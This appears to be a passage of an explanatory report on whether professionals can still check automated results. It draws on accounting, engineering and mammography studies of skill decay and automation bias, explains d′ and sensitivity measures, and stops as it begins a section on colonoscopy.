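# Whether experts can still check their tools: manual verification skill in mathematics, accounting, radiology and structural engineering

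## What is manual verification, and how can its loss be measured?

In manual verification, a person checks a computed result without relying on the tool that produced it. Software now does much of the calculating in accounting and structural engineering, marks suspicious areas on medical images for radiologists, and checks or even finds proofs for mathematicians. In all four professions, a person is still responsible for the result. Psychologists who study automation have warned since the early 1980s that people in this position may lose the ability to recognise wrong outputs because they no longer do the work that taught them what correct ones look like. Researchers can test whether this has happened, but the answer depends heavily on what they measure.

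A case from finance shows where manual verification is needed. In November 1994 Fidelity, an American investment company, estimated that its Magellan fund would pay shareholders $4.32 a share at the end of the year. In December it announced that the fund would pay nothing. Godfrey (1995), in *Computing error at Fidelity's Magellan fund*, relayed the explanation that the company's president had sent to shareholders. A tax accountant had to copy the fund's net gain or loss from its financial records into a separate spreadsheet for further calculation, and left out a minus sign. This turned a $1.3 billion loss into a $1.3 billion gain, which led to the incorrect payout estimate.

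A Fidelity spokeswoman said the company found the mistake "in the normal recalculation", according to Deseret News' *Fidelity says calculation error means no dividend for investors* (1994). The article also reports that the fund paid out $4.33 at the end of the previous year. Anyone who had compared the new estimate with that payout would have seen a difference of one cent and felt reassured.

The people who approved the estimate needed manual verification skill, which is the ability to tell whether a tool's output is right without relying on that tool. The $4.32 was a tool error, a term that covers any wrong output, whether caused by a software fault, a wrong input (as here) or a model that does not fit the case.

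### Ways of checking a result

The most direct check is to do the work again. This takes about as much effort as the original work, and its value depends on which figures it starts from. A recalculation that used the figures in Fidelity's spreadsheet would have repeated the missing sign, while one that started from the fund's records, which were correct throughout, could have exposed it. A check is independent when its errors do not come from the same source as the errors in the work. Independence is easy to overestimate. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) gives the example of a human reviewer and a second AI model that both rely on the same incorrect reference material.

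Checking a result often takes less work than repeating the calculation. Suppose a calculator gives 1,237,544 for 4,312 × 287. Rounding to 4,300 × 300 gives 1,290,000, so the answer is about the right size. But 1,273,544, in which two digits are swapped, would also pass this test. The inverse operation is a stricter check, because dividing by 287 gives exactly 4,312 for the right answer and about 4,437 for the wrong one. Conservation rules provide similar checks. The upward forces at a building's supports must equal the total load, and in double-entry bookkeeping debits must equal credits. Each of these checks tests only one property, so it can miss other errors. The books still balance if a bookkeeper enters the same wrong amount on both sides, and the forces still balance if an engineer leaves out the snow load.

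Some professions have more shortcuts for checking a result than others. A mammogram has no total to check against, so a radiologist who wants to check the software's marks has to read the image.

Recalculation and inverse operations are no help when software solves the wrong problem correctly. The roof of the Hartford Civic Center in Connecticut collapsed under heavy snow in 1978. *Another Look at Hartford Civic Center Coliseum Collapse* (Martin and Delatte) describes the computer analysis behind its design as innovative and extensive. During construction, the roof frame sagged twice as far as the software had predicted. According to the American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE 2020), the design engineers were untroubled and said that a gap of that size could be expected because the analysis contained simplifying assumptions. Later, a subcontractor complained that brackets would not fit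 because the frame had sagged so much. Running the program again would have returned the same prediction. The engineers had to judge whether the simplified roof in the computer still resembled the real one, and they judged wrongly. We cannot tell from this episode alone whether they lacked the skill to judge better or had it but trusted the program too much.

### Bainbridge's argument

The best-known reason to expect the skill to fade comes from industrial control rooms, where operators were moving from running a process to watching a computer run it. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, pointed out that designers who automate a plant because they think operators are unreliable still leave those operators to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

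Operators who take over a plant from automatic control need skills that they can maintain only by running it. An experienced operator can move the output smoothly to a new level with a few actions, while a novice makes it swing back and forth around the target. Physical skills deteriorate without use, so an expert who has spent years watching may perform like a novice. Operators usually take over when something has already gone wrong, which requires better than average skill. Diagnosis also depends on practice, because people retrieve knowledge efficiently only if they use it often, and they learn how a process behaves only by acting on it and seeing what follows. They retain little from classroom teaching without practice.

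Most of the people who monitored automated plants in 1983 had previously run plants by hand. Bainbridge reported a concern that the new systems were "riding on their skills", which later operators could not be expected to have. If so, the early record of an automated system overstates how well it will work with later operators. Bainbridge had no data on successive generations of operators, so this remained a prediction.

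Even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge called monitoring the computer an "impossible task". The company installed it because it decides faster than a person and takes more into account, so an operator cannot verify in real time that it is following its rules and can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable.

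Bainbridge's claim that real-time checking is impossible applies less strongly outside the control room. An operator may have seconds, but an accountant can take an afternoon and a mathematician a year, and Bainbridge concedes that people can be impressive problem solvers when they are not under time pressure. The claim is also weaker where checks are easy, since substituting a solution into an equation is often far easier than finding it. The argument about practice still holds, because skills can fade in an office as well as in a control room. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) extends that argument to people who supervise AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little direction.

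### Skill loss, missed learning and automation bias

An expert may pass a wrong output because of skill loss, missed learning or automation bias. Skill loss is the decline, through lack of practice, of an ability that a person once had. In missed learning, a newcomer never acquires the ability, because the tool does the work from which earlier generations learned it. Together, these two can be called skill erosion. In automation bias, the person could do better alone but follows the tool's wrong output or overlooks what it failed to flag. Medical educators similarly distinguish "deskilling" from "never-skilling", and OnlineMedEd's *Deskilling, Never-Skilling, Mis-Skilling* adds the case of a doctor who adopts a tool's errors as personal clinical reasoning.

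The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Refresher exercises may restore a skill that has faded, but someone who never had it needs to be taught it from the beginning. Neither kind of training does much for a person who has the skill but does not use it.

Many experiments have studied skill loss. The classic estimate comes from a 1998 meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of earlier studies, by Arthur and colleagues. *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023) reports that the 1998 analysis covered 189 data points from 53 articles. Performance had hardly changed within a day of training, but it had fallen by 1.4 standard deviations after a year or more without practice. A fall of that size would take an average performer down to about the bottom 8% of the original group. Accuracy declined about three times as much as speed, which is a concern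 for manual verification. However, the figure for a year or more is based on only about four data points, 2% of the total.

*Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025) pooled far more evidence, 1,344 effect sizes from 457 reports, and found a slower decline. Accuracy fell by 0.08 standard deviations a month, or about one standard deviation over a year if the rate holds. People lost half their training gains in accuracy after about six and a half months, and half their gains in speed after about thirteen. These figures are for skills with a motor component, such as inserting a breathing tube, after training has ended and practice has largely stopped. An accountant with twenty years' experience who still occasionally adds up a column by hand is in a different situation. The research gives good reason to expect some decay in professional checkers' skills, but little basis for predicting how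 much.

The standard review of automation bias is Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). They found the bias in novices and experts, and in teams as well as individuals, and concluded that training and instructions do not prevent it. They explain it mainly through attention, since people monitor automation least well when they have other tasks to attend to. If experts with intact skills make these errors too, a missed error is weak evidence that someone lacks the skill.

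### Telling them apart

Scores measured with the tool switched on cannot distinguish between the explanations. A wrong approval is consistent with all of them, and a correct approval may be due entirely to the tool. Scores with and without the tool can even move in opposite directions. In a simulation by Gan and Gan, the organisation with the most informative checking software found 99.3% of errors while the software worked and 21.5% when it first failed.

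So a test has to take the tool away and measure unaided detection, meaning how often a person finds a given kind of error or abnormality with the tool off. The pure cases would then look like this:

| | Unaided detection in the past | Unaided detection now | Effect of a wrong tool output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill loss | Good | Poor | Need not make things worse |
| Missed learning | Never good | Poor | Need not make things worse |
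| Automation bias | Good | Good | Person does worse than with no tool |

Real people may well show a mixture. A reviewer whose skill has faded has more reason to defer to the tool, for one thing.

To establish skill loss, a researcher would test the same people without the tool, once before it arrived and again after some years of using it. A lower score would show decline but not its cause. The later cases may have been harder, the participants may have made less effort, or people used to the software may have had trouble with the unaided display rather than with the judgement. A comparison group that never adopted the tool helps account for causes that affect both groups. If users drop from finding 70% of errors to finding 60%, and non-users drop from 70% to 66%, the tool can account for at most six of the ten points, and for all six only if the groups were otherwise alike. Observational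 studies without such a group, including a much-cited one on colonoscopy, leave the cause uncertain.

Missed learning has to be measured differently from lost skill, because someone who never learned to check by hand has no earlier score to compare with. The useful comparison is between newcomers of equal experience who trained with the tool and those who trained without it. Where that is impossible, the speed of relearning may help show whether a checker ever had the skill. Psychologists in the early twentieth century trained themselves to type or juggle, stopped for months or years, and started again. Their performance had dropped, but Tatel notes that they relearned the skill in less time than they had taken to learn it. A checker who recovers after a few days of practice therefore probably had the skill once.

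Researchers can measure automation bias by having the same people check comparable cases with and without a tool that is sometimes wrong. If they find 70% of errors unaided but only 40% when the tool has marked the work as correct, the 30-point difference measures the bias, regardless of how their skill has changed over the years.

### Sensitivity, specificity and d′

The share of errors found is a poor score on its own, since a reviewer who rejects everything finds them all. A fair test needs sound cases as well as faulty ones. Sensitivity, or the hit rate, is the share of real problems that the reviewer flags. Specificity is the share of sound cases that the reviewer passes. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound cases that the reviewer wrongly flags, so a specificity of 95% means a false-alarm rate of 5%.

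Take two reviewers who each examine 1,000 faulty and 1,000 sound cases. One finds 500 of the errors and raises 50 false alarms. The other finds 789 and raises 200. The second reviewer looks much better at finding errors, but may simply be quicker to raise an alarm. To separate skill from caution, signal detection theory uses a measure called d′ (d-prime):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Half of the curve lies below the middle, so z(0.50) = 0, and 5% lies below −1.645, so z(0.05) = −1.645. For the cautious reviewer, d′ = 0 − (−1.645) = 1.645. For the other reviewer, z(0.789) is about 0.803 and z(0.20) is about −0.842, so d′ is also about 1.645. Gan and Gan use these rates to show what an organisation gains by tolerating more false alarms.

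In the model behind the formula, every case gives the reviewer some impression of wrongness. Impressions from sound cases form a bell curve, those from faulty cases form a second bell curve centered on a higher value, and d′ is the distance between the two peaks. The reviewer raises an alarm whenever the impression passes a personal threshold. Moving the threshold changes both rates but does not change d′. If d′ is zero, the reviewer cannot tell faulty cases from sound ones.

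The two reviewers are equally skilled, but their results differ. If one case in a hundred is faulty, then among 10,000 cases the cautious reviewer finds 50 of the 100 errors and raises 495 false alarms, while the other finds 79 and raises 1,980. Which is preferable depends on how much harm a missed error does and who has to investigate the alarms. An organisation that sees its hit rate fall from 79% to 50% should check whether its false alarms have also fallen before concluding that its staff have lost skill.

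The measure also has weaknesses. Its formula assumes that both bell curves are equally wide, which researchers can test by having reviewers work at several levels of caution. Small tests also give very imprecise estimates. With 100 faulty and 100 sound cases, Gan and Gan put the standard error of d′ in this example at about 0.25. The usual 95% range is therefore about 1.15 to 2.14, which at a false-alarm rate of 5% corresponds to finding between 31% and 69% of errors. A test of this size would not reliably detect a modest decline.

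Natural errors are often too rare to fill even a test of that size, so testers can plant known errors, called seeded errors, in otherwise sound work. The score then applies only to the kinds of error they planted. Someone who catches every transposed digit may still miss an important omission in a roof model.

### The missing baseline

Engineers with slide rules missed errors too, so a finding that engineers today miss half of the errors seeded in a set of calculations would not show a decline unless we knew how many their predecessors missed. Bainbridge noticed that control room operators can also miss problems when they run a plant by hand. They see trouble in the variables they are using, but may be no better than people who only monitor the plant at noticing changes in the others.

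Old records rarely provide a past hit rate for comparison. They list only the errors that somebody caught or that ended in a visible failure, so the total number of errors is unknown. False alarms mostly went unrecorded as well. The work has also changed. Engineers now check analyses that nobody would have attempted by hand, and their hit rate could be lower because the material is harder, even if their skill has not declined.

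Skill loss can be measured by comparing past experts with today's experts working without their tools, while a comparison with today's experts using their tools measures the change in the safety of the result. A profession could do worse on the first comparison and better on the second, letting fewer errors through than before as long as its tools work.

Even the amount of practice often goes unrecorded. In 2013 the American aviation regulator encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often, out of concern that constant use of automation was not reinforcing manual skills. According to Gan and Gan, a government auditor found three years later that the regulator was poorly placed to determine how often pilots did so.

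## Do radiologists catch cancers that the computer misses?

Radiologists catch some of the breast cancers that screening software misses. But in two British experiments, published 22 years apart, people who had the software's output caught far fewer of these cancers than people working without it. Breast screening is one of the few fields in which researchers can measure how well people check a tool. A biopsy or a clear result at the next screening round shows whether a woman had cancer, so researchers can test people with and without the software's output on the same images.

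### What the marks were for

A mammogram is an X-ray image of the breast. In a screening programme, a reader examines mammograms of women without symptoms and decides whom to recall for further tests. Most readers are radiologists, though Britain also uses specially trained radiographers and other clinicians. About five women in a thousand turn out to have cancer, and readers miss some of the tumours.

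Developers designed computer-aided detection (CAD) to reduce these oversights. The software analysed a digitised mammogram and marked suspicious areas for the radiologist to assess. In June 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved a CAD system called ImageChecker. FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* (1998) describes it as pointing out areas that may deserve a second look after the radiologist's initial reading.

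If readers first search the whole image unaided, and then use the software's marks only to return to places they passed over, the software can add detections but cannot take any away. The product's labelling said that correct use would not increase the potential for missed lesions. *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues, 2013) contrasts that statement with its own results. The rule that readers search unaided first is hard to enforce because it concerns how carefully they look. They may search less thoroughly the first time if they know a second look is coming, or wait to see whether the software has marked a shadow they are unsure about.

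CAD spread quickly in the United States, for financial reasons as much as medical ones. Radiologists used it for fewer than 5% of screening mammograms in 2001, according to *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015). Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, raised its payment for CAD in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists used it for 74% of Medicare mammograms.

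Most of the marks that ImageChecker, a computer-aided detection (CAD) tool, placed on mammograms were false. It detected around 90% of cancers in early evaluations but placed an average of 2.06 marks on each case, according to *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004). The most optimistic estimate of its value that Lehman and colleagues consider is a 20% rise in the share of cancers found. At that rate, radiologists would find about one extra cancer for every 1,000 women screened, and would have to dismiss between 2,000 and 4,000 false marks to find it.

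Because the software made so many false marks, readers learned more from the absence of a mark than from its presence. In the test sets of an earlier British trial, ImageChecker left between 23% and 41% of healthy cases unmarked. Suppose that 10,000 women attend screening, 50 of them have cancer, and the software leaves 30% of the healthy cases and 10% of the cancers unmarked. About 7,000 women then have marked images, and 45 of them have cancer. That is 1 in 156, only slightly higher than the 1 in 200 for everyone screened. Of the roughly 3,000 women with unmarked images, 5 have cancer, or 1 in 600.

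Experience therefore gives a reader good reason to find an unmarked image reassuring, but the programme also relies on the reader to find the other five cancers.

### An experiment with 20 missed cancers

Alberdi and colleagues wanted to know how often readers err when the software does. In the earlier British trial, 50 readers examined 180 cases both with and without the ImageChecker software, which made no significant difference to their average sensitivity or specificity. But ImageChecker missed only about 16 of the cancers in that trial, too few to estimate reliably how often readers err in such cases.

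For the new experiment, the researchers assembled 60 cases, 30 of them cancers. ImageChecker had failed on 20 of the cancers, marking only the wrong places on 11 and nothing on 9. To keep readers from noticing that the software was doing unusually badly, the researchers made the set resemble the earlier ones in other respects, such as the number of cases and of correctly marked cancers. Twenty readers from the earlier trial then examined the cases with the software's output. The researchers told them to look at the films in the normal way before looking at the marks.

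They recalled only 52% of the women with cancer, compared with an average of 76% for readers with CAD in the earlier trial. Either the missing marks had misled them or the cancers were exceptionally hard to see. To find out, the researchers gave the same films to 19 other readers, who recalled 68% without the software.

| Type of case | Number of cases | Correct decisions with CAD | Correct decisions without CAD |
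|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer, correctly marked | 10 | 81% | 90% |
| Cancer, marks only in the wrong place | 11 | 53% | 66% |
| Cancer, no marks | 9 | 21% | 46% |
| Healthy, with marks | 12 | 92% | 87% |
| Healthy, no marks | 18 | 94% | 88% |

The gap was widest for cancers without any mark. All 20 readers with CAD missed two of these cancers, while 6 of the 19 unaided readers recalled one and 4 recalled the other. Readers with CAD also did slightly worse on correctly marked cancers, where the software should have helped, although that difference could be due to chance.

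The researchers could not assign readers to the two conditions at random, because they added the unaided group only after seeing the first results. This weakens the comparison, although they judged the groups equivalent in experience and qualifications. The group with CAD included more radiologists, 12 of 20 against 6 of 19, so lower ability is an unlikely explanation for its worse results.

Some of the cancers may also have been impossible to see. Six senior readers from the unaided group reviewed all 30 again, knowing where each cancer was. Based on their ratings, the researchers classed six cancers as probably undetectable on a mammogram. Without those six, sensitivity was 61% with CAD and 73% without it. For the remaining unmarked cancers, it was 33% with CAD and 54% without it. The difficulty of the films therefore explains part of the low scores, but very little of the gap between the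 groups.

The readers seem not to have noticed much. Only 10 of the 20 returned a questionnaire about the session with CAD. Four thought the software had missed its usual share of cancers. Five found its marks more useful than before because fewer were distracting.

### Worse at telling cases apart, or slower to recall?

Readers with CAD also raised fewer false alarms. They recalled 6% of the healthy women whose images had no marks, while unaided readers recalled 12%. This suggests that some of the lost cancers were the price of greater caution about recalling anyone. The measure d′, which separates a reader's ability to tell cases apart from the readiness to raise an alarm, gives a rough idea of how many. For the unmarked cases:

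With CAD: d′ = z(0.21) − z(0.06) = −0.806 + 1.555 ≈ 0.75

Without CAD: d′ = z(0.46) − z(0.12) = −0.100 + 1.175 ≈ 1.07

The alarm threshold is calculated from the false-alarm rate alone. With CAD, it was 1.55 standard deviations above the average impression that a healthy case makes, compared with 1.17 without CAD. Readers with the software needed stronger evidence to recall a woman whose images were unmarked.

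If the unaided readers had kept their d′ of 1.07 but adopted the stricter threshold, they would have recalled about 32% of the unmarked cancers instead of 46%. The stricter threshold therefore accounts for 14 of the 25 percentage points between the groups, and the lower d′ accounts for the other 11. Doing the calculation in the opposite order gives an even split, so reluctance to recall explains roughly half of the gap. Leaving out the four unmarked cancers that were probably invisible changes the d′ values to 1.11 and 1.28, and the stricter threshold then accounts for about 15 points of a 21-point gap.

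These figures are only an illustration. They pool the decisions of about 20 people in each group, whose personal thresholds surely differed, and they are based on just 9 cancers and 18 healthy cases. Dropping four of the cancers halves the difference in d′.

Still, the calculation fits one of the two explanations that Alberdi and colleagues suggest. Readers may have cut their search short when they saw no marks, and missed the tumour. Or they may have noticed something ambiguous and dismissed it because the software hadn't marked it. In the earlier trial, readers who had been unsure about a healthy case tended to move towards deciding correctly against recall when they saw the case with CAD. The software's designers meant it to help people find abnormalities, but readers appear to have used it to classify what they had already found.

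This behaviour may be reasonable. If the experiment's rates applied to the 3,000 women with unmarked images in the example above, readers with CAD would recall about 180 fewer healthy women and miss about one more cancer. Recall rates in tests differ from those in clinics, so the exact numbers would differ in practice, and people will disagree about whether the trade-off is worthwhile. But anyone who introduces the software to find more cancers should know that it may involve this trade-off.

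### The best readers may lose the most

A tool can help some readers and harm others even when its average effect is close to zero, as it was in the earlier British trial. Povyakalo and colleagues reanalyzed that trial, rating each cancer's difficulty by the share of readers who missed it without CAD and each reader's ability by the unaided hit rate minus the unaided false-alarm rate. On the ability scale, a perfect reader scores 1 and someone who guesses scores 0. The 50 readers ranged from 0.37 to 0.76.

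CAD raised the sensitivity of the 44 weaker readers on the 45 easier cancers by 1.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 2.8). It lowered the sensitivity of the six best readers on the 15 harder cancers by 14.5 points (95% confidence interval 3.4 to 25.7). Those six found about 40% of the harder cancers unaided but about 26% with CAD, so they lost their advantage over the other readers, who had found 29% unaided.

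The software correctly marked 37 of the 45 cancers that were easier for readers to find, but only 4 of the 15 harder ones. Readers and the software tended to miss the same tumours, so neither was a fully independent check on the other.

Povyakalo and colleagues call their analysis exploratory, with good reason. They chose the cutoffs between strong and weak readers, and between easy and hard cancers, after seeing where the effect of CAD seemed to change direction. For the best readers, the drop of 14.5 points amounts to 13 of only about 90 decisions. People selected for an unusually good score also tend to score lower on another occasion, even if their work hasn't changed. The researchers doubt that this had much influence, because readers' ability ratings were only weakly related to their sensitivity. A new trial that fixed the groups in advance would be more convincing.

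If the pattern is real, the software most harms the performance of the readers who are most likely to catch its errors.

### What happened in clinics

Test sets contain far more cancer than ordinary screening does, and radiologists may work differently when no patient is waiting for the result. Clinic records avoid both problems, but clinics choose whether to buy the software, so those that use it may differ from those that don't.

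After seven American mammography facilities adopted ImageChecker between 1998 and 2002, the share of women they recalled rose from 10.1% to 13.2%, and biopsies rose by about a fifth. Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, while specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2%. The rise in sensitivity could easily be due to chance, because only 156 women with cancer attended after the change. These figures give a d′ of 2.15 before CAD and 2.13 after it. On this rough measure, the radiologists had become no better or worse at recognising cancer but recalled women more readily. In a comparison across 43 facilities, adjusted for differences between patients and radiologists, overall accuracy was lower with CAD.

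In the British experiment, readers with CAD had become less likely to recall patients. Both results can be right, because marks encourage recalls where they appear and discourage them where they do not. The overall effect depends on how many marks there are and how seriously readers take them.

Lehman and colleagues examined a much larger set of 625,625 digital mammograms, which 271 radiologists read between 2003 and 2009. The radiologists used CAD for about four-fifths of the mammograms. Sensitivity was 85.3% with the software and 87.3% without it, and specificity was about 91.5% either way. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms in both cases. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with CAD made no difference, so inexperience with the software does not explain the lack of benefit.

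The comparison closest to a test for automation bias covers 107 radiologists who sometimes used CAD and sometimes did not. They found 83.3% of cancers with CAD and 89.6% without it, and their odds of finding a given cancer were about half as high with the software (odds ratio 0.53, 95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.97). Specificity was 90.7% with CAD and 89.6% without. Greater reluctance to recall patients would explain only about one of the six percentage points of lost sensitivity, so it seems that CAD use was associated with a poorer ability to distinguish cancer from non-cancer in this group.

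Lehman and colleagues advise caution about this result, with good reason. The typical radiologist in the group used CAD for 93% of mammograms, so the unaided readings were a small minority and, at the study's overall cancer rate, would have included only about 230 cancers. The radiologists often worked with CAD at one site and without it at another, and the sites may have differed in their patients or equipment. The confidence interval also comes close to 1, the value that would mean no effect.

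The strongest evidence in CAD's favour is a randomised trial that Fiona Gilbert and colleagues ran at three English screening centres. The trial, *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008), tested whether one reader with CAD could match the two people who normally read each mammogram in British programmes. Most of the 31,057 women had their mammograms read both ways. Of 227 cancers, two readers found 199 and one reader with CAD found 198. The single reader with CAD recalled slightly more women, 3.9% compared with 3.4%.

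This is a good result for the software, as two readers usually find more small cancers than one. But the trial had no group with a single reader working without CAD, so it does not measure how much the software added or whether it caused any misses. AuntMinnie's *Why are correct CAD marks ignored?* reports on a follow-up of 201 cancers for which the researchers knew where the software had put its marks. The single reader recalled 160 of them and dismissed a correct mark in another 16. That leaves 25 that the reader and the software apparently both missed. We do not know how many of those 25 the same reader would have found without the software.

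### Readers with newer AI

Newer AI systems attach a suspicion score to the areas they mark, and some also score the whole examination. They are more accurate than the CAD of the early 2000s, so radiologists have better reason to trust them.

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists assigned 50 mammograms to the standard categories that guide a patient's next steps. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, said to come from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists chose the right category for 79.7% of mammograms when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The very experienced group averaged more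 than 15 years in practice, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

Experience helped, but even the veterans were wrong more than half the time when the advice was wrong. There were only five veterans. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, points out that the AI was simulated, so the experiment measured how radiologists respond to advice they believe comes from a computer. The radiologists also saw advice with every mammogram, so there is no unaided score for the same images. The fall from 82.3% with correct advice to 45.5% with wrong advice therefore combines the help from one with the harm from the other, and it overstates the bias if correct advice raised the first figure.

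Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, used a real product and did measure unaided performance. Ten readers from England's national screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases without AI while a camera tracked their eyes. Six weeks later they read the same cases again with the AI's marks. The researchers had chosen the cases so that the AI was wrong on nearly half, missing 14 cancers and putting false marks on 14 healthy cases.

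When the readers could see the AI's output, their median sensitivity for the cancers that the AI missed fell from 71% to 39%.

More surprisingly, readers recalled fewer healthy women when they saw the AI's false marks. Specificity in those cases was only 21% without AI, meaning that readers recalled most of these women. It rose to 39% with AI, even though the AI had marked something on every image. This may be because a mark with a low suspicion score reassures a reader much as no mark would. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a case in which the AI put three marks on a healthy woman's images, with suspicion scores of 35%, 35% and 10%. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked an area for recall without AI, but only two did with it.

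Readers with AI therefore recalled fewer women in both groups of cases, which again suggests a stricter threshold. The AI may not have caused the whole change, because every reader worked without it first and with it second, and no group read the cases unaided both times. Readers may have been less suspicious in the second session for other reasons. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, adds that the readers had little experience of working with AI, so their habits might change with practice, for better or worse.

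The eye-tracking data are weaker than some accounts suggest. Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, writes that the data explained the mechanism, because readers searched less when the AI gave a reassuring output. For cancers that the AI had missed, readers did rest their eyes on fewer points, 0.44 a second instead of 0.47. Over a 25-second reading, which AuntMinnie gives as the median when the AI showed no marks, that is less than one point fewer. So small a change seems unlikely to have cut detection almost in half by itself. Some readers may have looked straight at a tumour and decided that it was nothing. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to count how often readers looked at the tumour itself before judging the case normal.

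Other experiments show that AI does not always make readers passive. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, radiologists read 150 examinations, half of them with cancer, and on average distinguished cancer from healthy tissue better when they had AI. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* examined second readers, who see a first opinion before giving their own. When the first opinion was wrong, their odds of reaching the right decision were roughly twice as high if it came from AI than if it came from a colleague, so readers evidently defer to people too. Their final accuracy was nevertheless lower after an AI first reading, 80.8% against 85.0%, because the AI raised more false alarms.

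The experiments are good evidence that automation bias exists in mammography, but they do not measure skill loss. Taib's readers found 71% of the AI's misses when they worked alone, and six weeks is too short for 14 years of experience to fade. None of these studies tested readers unaided both before they started using CAD and after years of relying on it. The American data are weak evidence that any loss was not large. The 107 radiologists who used CAD for most of their work still found 89.6% of cancers without it, compared with 87.3% for all unaided readings in the study, but nobody knows what their rate would have been before CAD arrived.

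### How screening can improve while checking gets worse

MASAI, a Swedish trial and the largest of AI in breast screening, had a favourable result. It randomly assigned 105,934 women either to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. The AI marked suspicious areas and scored each examination from 1 to 10. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, examinations that scored 10 went to two radiologists and the rest went to one.

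*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's main outcome, the number of interval cancers. These are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. They are useful to count because they include tumours that both the AI and the radiologists missed. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it (ratio 0.88, 95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to accept the AI as no worse if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%. The result met that standard, but it did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers.

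Sensitivity was higher with AI-supported screening than with two radiologists, 80.5% against 73.8%, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* summarises an earlier analysis, which found that the AI also reduced the number of readings by 44%.

A screening programme can find more cancers with AI even if its radiologists catch fewer of the ones the software misses. For example, if 100 women have cancer and the software correctly marks 80 of the tumours, radiologists working alone might find 66 of those 80 and 10 of the other 20, or 76 in total. With the software, they might find 74 of the marked tumours but only 5 of the unmarked ones, or 79 in total.

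More generally, the programme gains if

(share of cancers marked) × (gain on marked cancers) > (share missed) × (loss on missed cancers)

where the gain and the loss are changes in the readers' sensitivity. If AI misses 20% of cancers and readers' sensitivity for those falls by 32 percentage points, as in Taib's experiment, sensitivity for the marked cancers has to rise by at least 8 points to make up for it. If AI misses only 10%, a rise of 3.6 points is enough. More accurate software can thus make automation bias less costly even if it does nothing to reduce the bias itself.

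MASAI had a further advantage over simply showing marks to a reader, because its scores directed the second radiologist to the examinations most likely to contain cancer. The risk is in the examinations with lower scores, which only one radiologist reads. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* used Norwegian screening data and found that the older of two versions of an AI model gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers detected by screening. Under the Swedish rule, about one in eight of those cancers would have gone to a single radiologist, who would also have seen a score below the maximum. MASAI's overall results include any harm this caused and show that the benefits at least made up for it, but they don't measure how often the single radiologist caught cancers the AI had missed.

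That number becomes important if the software gets worse. Suppose that a faulty update, or a new X-ray machine that the AI handles badly, causes the software in the example above to mark only 50 of the 100 cancers. If readers still find 92.5% of marked cancers and 25% of unmarked ones, they will find about 59, compared with the 76 they would have found alone. This estimate is pessimistic because the newly unmarked cancers would probably be easier to see than the original 20, and readers might notice that something was wrong. But in the 2004 experiment, the software missed two-thirds of the cancers, and several readers thought it was working as usual or better. Hall quotes an editorial on the Taib experiment by Paola Clauser, a breast radiologist in Vienna, who recommends that hospitals regularly test their AI on a separate set of cases representative of their own patients, since even experienced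 radiologists might overlook a change in its performance.

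## Does unaided performance fall after a tool becomes routine?

No published study seems to have tested radiologists' unaided performance both before they adopted software and after long routine use. *Augmentation or erosion?* searched four medical databases in the summer of 2026, partly for studies of doctors' unaided performance after exposure to AI. The only such study it appraised was about colonoscopy. Its author chose studies selectively, so it could have missed a radiology study.

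The closest evidence comes from two fields outside the four professions, colonoscopy and flying, where researchers have tested experienced people with the tool switched off. In one much-cited study, doctors working without AI found fewer precancerous growths after it had become routine than before, but two other studies found no decline. Airline pilots who normally rely on automation could still control an aircraft by hand, but had more trouble working out where they were and what to do next.

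### The Polish colonoscopy study

In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist passes a camera through the colon and inspects the lining while drawing the camera back out. The doctor looks mainly for adenomas, benign growths that can turn into cancer, and can usually remove them on the spot. AI software helps by marking suspected growths on the screen during the examination.

The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop colorectal cancer later. AGA's *Late post-colonoscopy cancers tied to detection rate* reports ten years of Dutch data suggesting that even cancers diagnosed more than four years after a colonoscopy may come from growths the doctor missed.

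The rate can fall because doctors miss more adenomas or because fewer patients have them. It does not measure sensitivity, because nobody knows how many patients had an adenoma that went unseen.

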